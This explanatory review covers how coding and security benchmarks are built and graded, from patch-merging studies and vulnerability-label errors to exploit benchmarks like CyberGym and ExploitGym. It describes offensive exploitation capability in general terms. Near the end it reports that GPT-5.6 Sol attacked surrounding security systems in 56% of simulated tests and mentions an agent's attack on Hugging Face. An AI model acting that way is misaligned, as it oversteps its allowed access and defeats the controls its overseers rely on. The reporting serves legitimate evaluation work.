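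Rerunning code is a more reliable way to judge its quality than relying on the project's history. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran agents' patches meant to make software faster. Of 30 merged patches, 18 delivered the claimed speedup, three delivered a smaller one, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover. Of 23 rejected patches, six delivered the claimed speedup.

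Merging was therefore some indication of quality, but many merged patches didn't work and some rejected ones did. The comparison is rough because the merged patches all changed a test, while the rejected ones all reported a measurement. Qi and colleagues also call their check of the rejected patches a pilot, with three runs per patch. Across all 1,262 patches in their study, acceptance depended more on the agent's track record with the project than on the kind of fix or the evidence for it.

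None of these datasets includes failed human attempts at the issues in SWE-bench. Evaluators could approximate such data by recovering the first version of each gold patch from its pull request, where it survives, and running the hidden tests on it. They could also check whether later commits reverted or corrected the gold patch.

### Grading by a maintainer's standards

An evaluator can have maintainers write down their standards in advance instead of asking them to review every patch. Cognition did this in FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

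For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those whose failure would stop them from merging the patch. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including style and readability. Some criteria are ordinary tests, some limit which files the agent may change, and others rely on a language model to judge the code. If the agent wrote its own tests, the grader can run them on the unrepaired code, where they should fail.

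One grading method addresses the problem with pylint's get_annotation function. When an agent chooses a different name from the one the tests expect, a language model adapts the tests or the agent's code to match. This should reject fewer correct patches, although the model could make mistakes. To check the criteria, each author writes a deliberately bad patch designed to pass and a valid alternative that should pass.

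A task from a C++ project shows how strict the criteria can be. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer made this a blocker because the warning would be split if someone later changed where the function sends its output. The reason is sensible, but another maintainer might have accepted the code, just as METR's reviewers disagreed with earlier decisions to merge.

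Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and more blockers. Some of the new criteria test thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are average scores, not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge.

In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the original solutions, and an AI agent found a security vulnerability in one of them. Some of the differences may not be corrections, since tasks can combine several pull requests or start from a new request, according to Lu and colleagues. Still, people trying to write a careful reference solution usually did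 not keep the merged patch unchanged.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro. The figure comes from Cognition's own analysis, and outsiders can't easily check it because the company keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Cognition also sells Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure coding agents.

Lu and colleagues give no score for human developers, so readers can't tell whether an agent that scores 45.5% is worse than a typical contributor. Many human patches might also fail such strict criteria. Cognition could find out by grading human contributors' first drafts the same way, without telling the graders who wrote them.

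## Labelling code as vulnerable from its history

An evaluator can check an ordinary bug fix by running the project's tests, but evaluating tools that search code for security flaws often requires a collection of functions, each labelled vulnerable or safe. Developers rarely record which function contained a flaw, so researchers infer it from the commit that fixed it. Errors in these labels have made weak tools look useful.

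### From a CVE entry to a labelled function

CVE-2021-44878 is a flaw in pac4j, a Java library that websites use to log people in. A login service sends the website an ID token, which states who the user is and normally carries a digital signature. If the signing algorithm was "none", pac4j accepted the token without verifying a signature, which could let an attacker pose as someone else. *VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw through the library's history. A commit from December 2021 fixed the flaw by making pac4j reject unsigned tokens unless the website's configuration allows them.

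To turn such an entry into labels, researchers find the commit that fixed the vulnerability and compare the code before and after it. They label each function that the commit changed as vulnerable in its old version and safe in its new one. They also label functions that the commit didn't change as safe. BigVul, a 2020 dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions, uses this method and takes its unchanged functions from the files that the fix changed.

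For pac4j, the method would correctly label the function that accepted unsigned tokens as vulnerable. But the repaired code also reads a setting called isAllowUnsignedIdTokens. If the same commit edited a harmless existing function to support that setting, the method would label that function as vulnerable too.

### How often the labels are wrong

*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) took a random sample of 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two researchers read each function, its fixing commit and any vulnerability report, then judged whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw.

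| Dataset | Source of the "vulnerable" labels | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Juliet | Programs generated to contain known flaws | 100% |
| Devign | Commits found by keyword, then checked by hand | 80.0% |
| BigVul | Fixes linked from vulnerability reports | 54.3% |
| D2A | Code-scanner warnings that disappeared after a bug fix | 28.6% |

BigVul's sample had 32 wrong labels. Fifteen came from the wrong commit, so the code had no connection to the reported flaw. Many of these errors were in functions from the Chromium browser project, which supplies 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions. BigVul took its fixes from GitHub, but Chromium's main development happens elsewhere. Another nine functions had changed only as part of tidying up around a fix. The last eight had irrelevant changes, such as one in FFmpeg that replaced a number with a named constant of the same value.

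Croft and colleagues also trained a detector on each dataset and tested it on the functions they had checked. Correcting the labels cut the detector's precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, by 50% on BigVul and 80% on D2A. These drops add little information beyond the rate of wrong labels, because every function in the sample was originally labelled vulnerable, which guaranteed perfect precision before the correction.

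Other researchers have found even lower label accuracy. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) cite a figure of 25% for BigVul from the creators of another dataset. They measured 24% for Devign themselves, where Croft and colleagues had found 80%. The samples of 50 and 70 functions are small, but chance can't explain a gap that large.

The two teams judged labels by different standards. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed code was relevant to the reported flaw, and counted unclear cases as correct. Ding and colleagues asked whether the commit fixed a security flaw at all, and whether the labelled function was itself vulnerable. They found that many of Devign's commits did not fix security flaws. They also rejected labels where the flaw arose from several functions working together.

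The stricter standard is right for a test that shows a model a single function and asks whether it is vulnerable. But as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, the function alone may not contain enough information to answer, because its safety can depend on whether other code has already checked its inputs.

Datasets that start from CVE entries also miss flaws that developers fixed without requesting a CVE. Rants of Deranged Squirrel's *VDB Woes* (2026) lists missing vulnerabilities among the most common problems with vulnerability databases. Devign was built by searching commit messages instead, but the search sometimes found a fix on one branch of a project and missed the same fix on another. Identical code therefore appeared in the dataset as both vulnerable and safe, though this affected less than 1% of entries.

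### PrimeVul

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset in 2024 to correct these problems. They merged BigVul with three similar collections and left out Devign because so many of its commits were unrelated to security.

"Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models: How Far Are We?" labelled a function vulnerable if it was the only one that a security fix changed. It also labelled a function vulnerable if the description in the National Vulnerability Database named the function, or named its file and the fix changed no other function in that file. It dropped commits in which no function met these conditions. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions. In samples checked by hand, 86% of the labels from the single-function rule were right, as were 92% of those based on descriptions.

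The rules that produced this accuracy also made the sample less representative. They favour flaws that developers could repair in one function, and exclude many that were vaguely described and required changes to several functions.

In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test data were exact copies of functions in the training data, so a model could recognise them instead of analysing them. Ding and colleagues then removed duplicates, keeping one copy of each function. They stripped out spaces, tabs and line breaks before comparing functions, to catch copies that differed only in layout.

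PrimeVul also splits its data by date, using the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit stay in the same set. Earlier researchers had usually divided functions at random, so a model could train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the older, vulnerable version.

Ding and colleagues trained five small open models on each dataset. The table shows the models' F1 scores, which combine precision with recall, the share of vulnerable functions that a model finds. A perfect score is 100%.

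| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.26% | 3.09% | 18.05% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.30% | 1.91% | 19.61% |
| UniXcoder | 65.46% | 1.94% | 21.43% |
| CodeT5 | 64.93% | 5.82% | 19.70% |
| CodeBERT | 62.88% | 4.49% | 20.86% |

Ding and colleagues emphasize StarCoder2's fall from 68.26% to 3.09%. The fall to 18.05% is a fairer comparison, because the model is then trained and tested on the same kind of data. That fall is still very large, but not all of it comes from better labels.

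Some of the drop in F1 from BigVul to PrimeVul is because vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 even if the model is just as good. Vulnerable functions make up 2.7% of PrimeVul's test data and 5.8% of BigVul. If StarCoder2's precision and recall on BigVul were about equal, this difference alone would lower its F1 from 68% to about 57%.

Duplicates probably explain little of the fall. When Croft and colleagues removed near-copies shared between BigVul's training and test data, their detector's overall performance hardly changed, but the same step cut performance on D2A by 82%. Most of the remaining fall must come from the new labels, the split by date and the mix of flaws, but Ding and colleagues changed all of these together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

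PrimeVul also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for this task. StarCoder2 classified 97.0% of the test functions correctly, but a program that labelled every function safe would have scored 97.3%. Ding and colleagues therefore measured the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of safe ones. StarCoder2 missed 89.64%, which means it found about 72 of the 695 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's test data, with up to 126 false alarms.

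Larger models did not solve the problem at the time. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4 vulnerable functions paired with their repaired versions. Even when told to reason step by step, GPT-4 labelled both functions correctly in only 12.94% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. In more than half of the pairs, it called both versions vulnerable. These scores are largely out of date because current models are far better at finding flaws, but the faults in the older datasets remain.

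### Tracing a flaw to its origin

PrimeVul labels the code as it stood just before the fix, but by then a flaw may have been in the project for years. Researchers need to know which commit introduced the flaw before they can work out which releases were affected, or whether a reviewer could have caught it when it was added. CVE entries don't normally include that commit.

The standard way to find the commit that introduced a bug is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. SZZ takes the lines that the bug's fix deleted and uses the project's history to find the commit that last changed each one. Those commits are the candidates for having introduced the bug (Risse and Böhme, 2026, *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*).

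SZZ assumes that the fix deleted the lines that caused the problem. Many flaws are missing checks, and if the fix only adds a check, SZZ has no deleted lines to trace. Even when the fix does delete lines, SZZ can trace the wrong ones. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel's file-sharing code, where developers fixed a memory error by adding a length check to an existing condition. Git records an edited line as one deletion and one addition, so SZZ traces the flaw to the commit that introduced the original condition. The vulnerable code was further down, where the program used the unchecked length.

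SZZ has trouble with a vulnerability in pac4j because the code moved. The vulnerable lines date from August 2016, but a developer moved them into a new file in November 2018, and Git's line-by-line history of that file starts with the move. Lu, Han and colleagues ran two descendants of SZZ, one designed for vulnerabilities and one that uses a language model, and both identified the 2018 commit as the source of the vulnerability. Anyone who relied on that result would have considered more than two years of vulnerable versions safe.

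Such errors are common. Since 2013, Linux developers have labelled many fixes with the commit that introduced the bug, so researchers can check SZZ's results against these labels. On a sample of these fixes, Risse and Böhme measured an F1 of 0.54 for the original SZZ and 0.64 for the best method of 2025. Some versions of SZZ find more of the bug-introducing commits only by flagging many more commits. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), the version with the highest recall found 72% of the bug-introducing commits, but only 9% of the commits it flagged were correct. Flagging several commits for one fix is rarely justified, since *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) found that 96.1% of Linux bug fixes had a single introducing commit.

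The two methods that failed on pac4j did even worse on VICBench, a set of 100 vulnerabilities. The one that uses a language model had an F1 of 40.1% on the full set. The other had an F1 of 33.3% on the 40 Java and C++ vulnerabilities that Lu, Han and colleagues tested it on. The fixes in VICBench change 38.6 lines on average, so a method has many irrelevant lines to follow.

AI agents are much better at finding the change that introduced a fault. Risse and Böhme gave an agent the fix and a list of earlier commits to the same files. The agent worked out short strings likely to appear in the faulty change, searched for them, and read the matches. It reached an F1 of 0.81 on the Linux sample. To prevent cheating, they removed the developers' labels and blocked web access. They also ran an earlier version of the agent on 100 fixes from after the model's training cutoff. It did slightly better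 on those than on older ones, so memorization probably doesn't explain the result.

Even careful annotators find some cases difficult. For VICBench, an experienced programmer and an AI agent each tried to identify the commit that introduced each flaw, and they agreed in 71 of 100 cases. A second person settled the rest. A security engineer then checked 11 of the final answers and agreed with all 11.

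Mistakes about origins also affect official records. Lu, Han and colleagues cite earlier work that found wrong version information in the National Vulnerability Database for 99 of 172 CVEs. Qi, Wang and colleagues found another 16 wrong entries with their own tracing method, and the database's staff confirmed and corrected all of them.

### Testing code review on the original mistake

Agents can now reconstruct a flaw's history well enough to build a benchmark from it, if someone checks their work. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to build SecPRBench, which tests whether a reviewing agent can spot a vulnerability introduced by a code change. Most earlier benchmarks of this kind created the vulnerable change by reversing a later fix, which makes the task easier to build but points the reviewer to the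 code that developers repaired.

Yang and colleagues collected security reports from nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They included flaws without a CVE, but kept only flaws fixed between January 2025 and June 2026. An agent then traced each flaw back to the commit that introduced it and helped prepare a repaired version of that commit by adding the later fix. Of 768 candidates, 265 made it into the benchmark.

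To validate a case, the researchers usually ran an input that triggers the flaw on three versions of the code. The flaw had to be absent before the introducing commit, present after it, and absent again once they added the fix. Automated checks were enough for 217 cases. People judged the other 48, which included timing errors that are hard to reproduce. Seven of those are failed attempts to fix an existing flaw, so they did not introduce it.

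The reviewing agents saw the change, its commit message and the surrounding code, but no later history. Claude Opus 5.5, also one of the eight models tested, judged whether their reports explained the real cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, GPT-6 Sol 76.2%, GLM 5.3 74.7% and Opus 5.5 74.0%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%. Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws.

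In 68% of misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A benchmark that scored only the location, or only a verdict of vulnerable or safe, would have counted these as successes. Scoring only the location would also have counted as correct about three-quarters of the reports on the repaired versions, where the flaw no longer existed.

The results also suggest that PrimeVul's labelling rules leave out difficult cases. The eight models found, on average, 69.6% of flaws whose cause was in a single file, but only 38.5% of those whose cause involved five or more. These counts include files that a reviewer needs just for understanding the flaw, so they don't exactly match the number of files that a fix changes.

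Opus 5.5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, which could have biased the results in its favour. But when Yang and colleagues replaced an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5's result changed on only seven tasks, improving on four and worsening on three. A greater weakness is that a language model wrote the reference explanations and the researchers did not check all of them by hand.

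### AI agents in the fixes

Researchers normally assume that a human developer wrote a security fix, but this assumption is becoming less reliable. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of 7,643 repositories for signs that AI agents had worked on security fixes. They started from the 35,774 advisories (published notices of vulnerabilities) that GitHub's staff had reviewed by September 2026.

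The researchers looked for commits that credited an agent, came from an agent's account, or added instructions or settings for one. They kept only those whose full identifier appeared in an advisory. They did not include a commit just because its project used agents.

This produced 498 advisories, which two of the researchers checked by hand. They removed 29 because the rules had matched human contributors named Devin instead of Cognition's agent of the same name. Of the remaining 469, 448 cited a commit that credited an agent directly. The other 21 cited commits that only added agent instructions or settings, which is much weaker evidence that an agent helped to write the fix. Claude appeared in 306 of the 448, and GitHub Copilot in 57.

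The share of advisories with any of these signs rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026, and was between 6.4% and 9.9% in each of the last three months. The true share of fixes that involve agents is probably higher, since developers can omit the credit and some ways of merging a pull request delete it. But a cited commit may be a test or a release rather than the fix itself, and a credit doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote. Segal and colleagues did not test whether the fixes worked. Still, an evaluator who uses recent fixes as a human baseline now needs to check who wrote them.

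### Code in which nobody has found a flaw

A "safe" label usually means only that no one has reported a problem. The pac4j flaw was in the library for more than five years before the fix. Someone building a dataset in 2020 would have had no reason to label that code vulnerable, and an evaluator using the dataset would have counted a detector's correct warning as a false alarm.

Croft and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of safe labels, because no source can confirm that code has no flaws. They found functions in BigVul labelled both safe and vulnerable, because a later CVE had exposed a flaw in code that the dataset had already recorded as safe. In an earlier study, Croft and other researchers found at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as known ones in their data.

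Even a low rate of undiscovered flaws in code labelled safe can distort results, and it penalizes better detectors more because they find more of those flaws. PrimeVul's test data contains 25,216 functions labelled safe, so a false-alarm limit of 0.5% allows 126 false alarms. If one in 200 of those functions had an undiscovered flaw, a detector that found all of them would reach that limit through correct warnings alone.

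AI systems are already finding flaws that people missed. In Cognition's 2026 work on FrontierCode, an AI agent found a vulnerability in a solution that maintainers had merged, and agents tested on CyberGym have also found new flaws. Yang and colleagues therefore do not treat every SecPRBench report that matches no known flaw as a false alarm. This is fair to the agents, but it means the benchmark can't be used to measure how many of their warnings are wrong. An agent that reports many problems may find more of the known flaws, and the only penalty is the time a developer spends reading the reports.

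### Changes in the databases since 2024

The number of recorded vulnerabilities has grown much faster than the capacity to check them. The total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*), more than twice as many entries as NIST added details to in 2025, its most productive year. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every entry and moved its backlog from before March to a "Not Scheduled" category.

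NIST used to score the severity of every vulnerability itself, but it now normally accepts the score from the organisation that submitted the entry, if it provided one. An evaluator who compares "high-severity" flaws from 2023 and 2026 may therefore be comparing NIST's judgements with those of software vendors, who may be more lenient about their own products.

GitHub's database has changed in a similar way. Segal and colleagues counted 10,492 reviewed advisories from the first nine months of 2026, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. Between July 2022 and August 2025, 44% of the advisories they analysed came from projects' own notices on GitHub rather than from the National Vulnerability Database. For recent months, mostly in 2026, the share is about 80%. A sample from 2026 therefore represents different projects from an older one, and a rise in advisories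 is not good evidence that code has become less secure, because people may be finding and reporting more flaws.

Publication dates in CVE records are also unreliable. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) reports that MITRE plans to retire the system responsible in 2027. Evaluators often check for contamination by comparing a model's results on flaws from before and after its training cutoff. If they sort flaws by these dates, they may put some on the wrong side of the cutoff. The date of the fixing commit, which PrimeVul and SecPRBench use, is a better choice, although a flaw may have been public before its fix.

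US agencies are trying to improve the records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity agency CISA set out a framework for better CVE data in September 2026. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST has asked for public suggestions on adapting its database to AI-powered research. Better records could make comparisons with earlier years even harder unless the agencies also correct old entries. To measure progress over several years, an evaluator would do better to keep a fixed copy of the data and test old and new models on the same flaws.

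## Known vulnerabilities as tests of attack capability

Besides recognising a flaw in source code, an attacker has to reach it in a running program and use it to do something the program's owner did not allow. To test this, evaluators rebuild an old, vulnerable version of real software in an isolated environment and let an agent attack it. Because they can see whether the attack works, they depend less on the error-prone labels in datasets such as BigVul.

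CVE-Bench, CyberGym and ExploitGym all use publicly known vulnerabilities, but they differ in what the agent receives and what counts as success.

| | CVE-Bench | CyberGym | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 40 critical web vulnerabilities from the National Vulnerability Database | 1,507 flaws in 188 projects, found by Google's OSS-Fuzz | 898 flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel |
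| What the agent receives | The address of a running website, sometimes with a description of the flaw | Source code, a short description and a program to test inputs on | Source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw |
| Task | Cause any of eight kinds of damage | Trigger the flaw | Use the flaw to run unauthorised code |
| Proof of success | An automatic check for the damage | A crash before the patch and none after it | A secret string, plus a judge's finding that the agent used the intended flaw |

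### CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) draws on vulnerabilities published in a six-week period in May and June 2024. It includes only reproducible flaws in open-source web applications with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. Setting up one application and a working attack took 5 to 24 hours of human labour. At that rate, its 40 tasks would take 200 to 960 hours, which helps explain why the benchmark is so small.

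One of the tasks uses a plugin for running online courses on WordPress sites. Several of its functions failed to check whether a user had permission, so anyone could add, change or delete data. The agent may pursue any of eight goals, such as reading secret files, altering the database, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. A grading program then inspects the site, for instance by comparing a numerical fingerprint of one table with the original to detect changes to the database.

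The grader checks for damage, regardless of which flaw the agent used, which is how GPT-4o could pass a task in CAISI's tests by flooding the server with data. *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that a later audit found validity problems in the benchmark's original design. Version 2.0 fixed them, and version 2.1 replaced one of the success criteria.

Zhu and colleagues tested agents in two settings. In the "one-day" setting, the agent reads the published description of the flaw, like an attacker looking for sites that have not yet installed a fix. In the "zero-day" setting, named for vulnerabilities that the software's developers do not yet know about, it gets no description. With five attempts per task, the best agents succeeded on 13% of tasks with the description and 10% without it. *CyberEvolver* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 90% in OpenAI's own tests by February 2026.

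The "zero-day" name is misleading for recent models. All 40 flaws have been public since mid-2024, so the training data of a model trained since then may include descriptions of them even if its prompt does not.

### How fuzzing supplied CyberGym's tasks

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watches for failures. Many memory errors have no visible effect when they happen, so developers usually combine fuzzers with sanitizers. Sanitizers are checks, added when the program is compiled, that stop it with an error report if it does something like read memory it has not reserved.

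OSS-Fuzz, a service Google has run since 2016, continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects with automatically generated inputs and has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities. It saves the input that triggered each flaw and reruns it on new versions of the project. When the input stops causing a crash, OSS-Fuzz records the flaw as fixed.

In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used these saved inputs to find the commit that fixed each flaw. OSS-Fuzz updates projects daily, so the fix must be among the commits from the last day before the crash disappeared. The researchers ran a binary search over that day's commits, testing the input at each step, to find the first commit where it no longer caused the crash. This is much more reliable than searching commit messages for security-related words.

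GPT-4.1 then turned the commit's message into a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long. Wang and colleagues removed tasks whose messages were too vague or covered several fixes. The agent has to match the description to the relevant part of a project, and the median project has 387,491 lines of code.

In one task, the image program GraphicsMagick read a section of an image file without checking that the section was at least five bytes long. An agent using GPT-4.1 found the function named in the description and made a small image file with a section that was too short. Its first file did nothing, but its second crashed the program.

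That crash alone does not prove that the agent reproduced the right flaw, because an old version of a program may have several. Wang and colleagues therefore run the same file on the patched version. If that version also crashes, the patch did not remove the cause, and the agent has probably triggered a different flaw. A crash only in the unpatched version indicates that the input triggers the flaw that the developers fixed.

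### CyberGym's scores and the contamination check

The best agent in the 2025 preprint of *CyberGym* reproduced 11.9% of the flaws. In the 2026 version, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 17.9% on the full benchmark and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a random sample of 300 tasks. Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 74%, and the security news site CyberMaterial reports 85.6% for an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, up from 81.8% for its preview. Wang and colleagues limited agents to 100 steps per task, so higher limits in later tests may account for some of the increase.

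Scores have little room left to improve. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, which roughly matches Wang and colleagues' own check of 300 tasks. It also suspects that the instructions don't make clear enough that the agent must trigger the described flaw rather than a different one. Anthropic has reported that leading models can crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. Many of the remaining failures are therefore probably crashes caused by the wrong flaw, and these are weak evidence that a model is less dangerous.

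AI companies have started to rely on harder tests. The four public benchmarks OpenAI adopted for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 do not include CyberGym. Anthropic highlights ExploitBench and ExploitGym among the tests on which Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5.

To check for training-time contamination, Wang and colleagues compared each model's success on flaws disclosed before and after the end of its training data.

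| Model | Disclosed before | Disclosed after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and three of the four models did slightly better on the newer flaws. But no model solved more than 11 of the newer tasks, so the check could easily miss a real effect. GPT-4.1's results are compatible with a true drop of about eight points, which would be most of its score.

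The check also cannot settle the question for the models that now score above 80%. CyberGym's newest flaw became public in April 2025. For a model trained on data from after that date, the benchmark contains no unseen flaws to compare with the rest, so an evaluator would have to add new ones.

### Flaws that the record had missed

Agents trying to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered another. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed the patched version of a program, and 35 of those also crashed the latest version. The researchers traced these 35 crashes to nine previously unreported flaws, which had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

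Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without any description to guide them. The models found another 25 new flaws, for a total of 34. OSS-Fuzz supports all of these projects, so years of automated testing had not found every flaw. When the paper appeared, only four of the 34 flaws had a CVE entry.

In another 18 cases, an agent's input triggered the original flaw in the version that was supposed to have fixed it. OSS-Fuzz had recorded these flaws as fixed because its own saved input no longer caused a crash. An agent could therefore have found the right flaw and still failed the test, because the patched version crashed too. Wang and colleagues replaced these patched versions with later ones in which the flaw was completely fixed.

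The eighteen incomplete patches found amount to about 1% of the benchmark, but the true number is probably higher. Researchers found these only because an agent happened to produce an input that exposed them, and the agents of 2025 failed most tasks.

### ExploitGym and the intended flaw

*ExploitGym*, a May 2026 paper by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, tested whether agents could go from crashing a program to running an attacker's code. The agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and must develop it into a working exploit, an attack that runs code without authorisation. A crash is usually a nuisance, but an exploit of this kind can give the attacker control of the machine.

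Each target contains a randomly generated secret string that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. Reading the string is strong proof that an attack worked, but it doesn't show which flaw the agent used. Two AI judges therefore read the log of each successful run, and people settle any disagreement.

The judges lowered both models' scores and widened the gap between them. Claude Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but the judges credited them with only 157 and 120 successes, respectively. In most of the runs the judges rejected, the agent had come across an easier flaw near the intended one and used that instead.

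The stricter count is better for comparing models on the same problem. It also excludes runs in which an agent used an old vulnerability it remembered from training. But a real attacker would use any flaw that worked. An agent that finds its own way to break in is arguably more dangerous than one that follows the intended route, yet the main score counts it as a failure.

The judges seem accurate. On 58 runs that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the GPT-5.5 judge made no mistakes and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge made two, both times accepting an exploit that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge graded Mythos Preview's runs. If it wrongly accepted exploits of unrelated flaws at the same rate there, two in 28, the Rogan–Gladen correction would lower Mythos Preview's 157 successes to about 152.

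The original version had 898 tasks: 520 flaws in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 in the Linux kernel. Since July 2026, OpenAI has used a version with 869 tasks (502, 181 and 186, respectively). OpenAI gives no reason for the change, but since all three groups shrank slightly, someone probably removed faulty tasks. The effect on scores is small. If Mythos Preview had failed all 29 missing tasks, its score would rise from 17.5% to 18.1%.

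A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many of the tasks are possible. Some flaws can crash a program but can't be used to take it over. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the flaws were exploitable with standard defences switched off. CyberMaterial reports that the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5%. If the creators are right, that score is 56–66% of the maximum possible.

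Three other factors make a model look less capable than it might be in the hands of a determined attacker. The main results come from runs with a two-hour limit, and Mythos Preview reached 204 successes when it had six hours. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable, and it succeeded less often than the older Opus 4.6.

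However, the main results overstate what the agents could do to well-protected software. Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran the successful tasks with standard defences switched on, such as placing a program's data at unpredictable addresses. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21.

OpenAI now runs ExploitGym offline, and agents can't install packages during a run, which makes it harder to repeat July's attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI has also used the hardest tasks to test how models behave. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes simulated tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

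### Harder tests from browser flaws

ExploitBench, created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 patched flaws in V8 with standard defences switched on. According to Epoch AI, these defences include the heap sandbox, which limits the damage from a memory error. The agent receives both the vulnerable code and the patch. It gets credit for up to 16 steps towards running its own code, so the benchmark can measure progress among agents that never complete an attack.

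GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning level OpenAI tried. Under OpenAI's scoring, this means Astra exploited every flaw at least once in five attempts. OpenAI thinks contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different V8 vulnerability from 2024 and used it to run its own code. The ExploitGym judges would have rejected this run.

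OpenAI therefore built a private version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory does not explain all of its advantage. It also found two zero-day vulnerabilities during the test and used them in its attacks.

SEC-bench Pro is closer to a search for new flaws. It has 183 vulnerabilities in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox. The agent learns which source files are relevant and the broad type of flaw, but gets no detailed description, patch or crash report. It must find the flaw and write an input that triggers it. The grader runs this input on the vulnerable, patched and latest versions.

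OpenAI found that the public grader was not good enough at tracing a crash to its cause, which limited the score that even a perfect agent could get. OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the log and checks whether repairing the relevant source files would stop the attack. Comparing versions is an objective test that takes few resources, but it is evidently not enough on its own to identify exactly which flaw caused a crash.

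### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High capability in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in real operations automatically. A model reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

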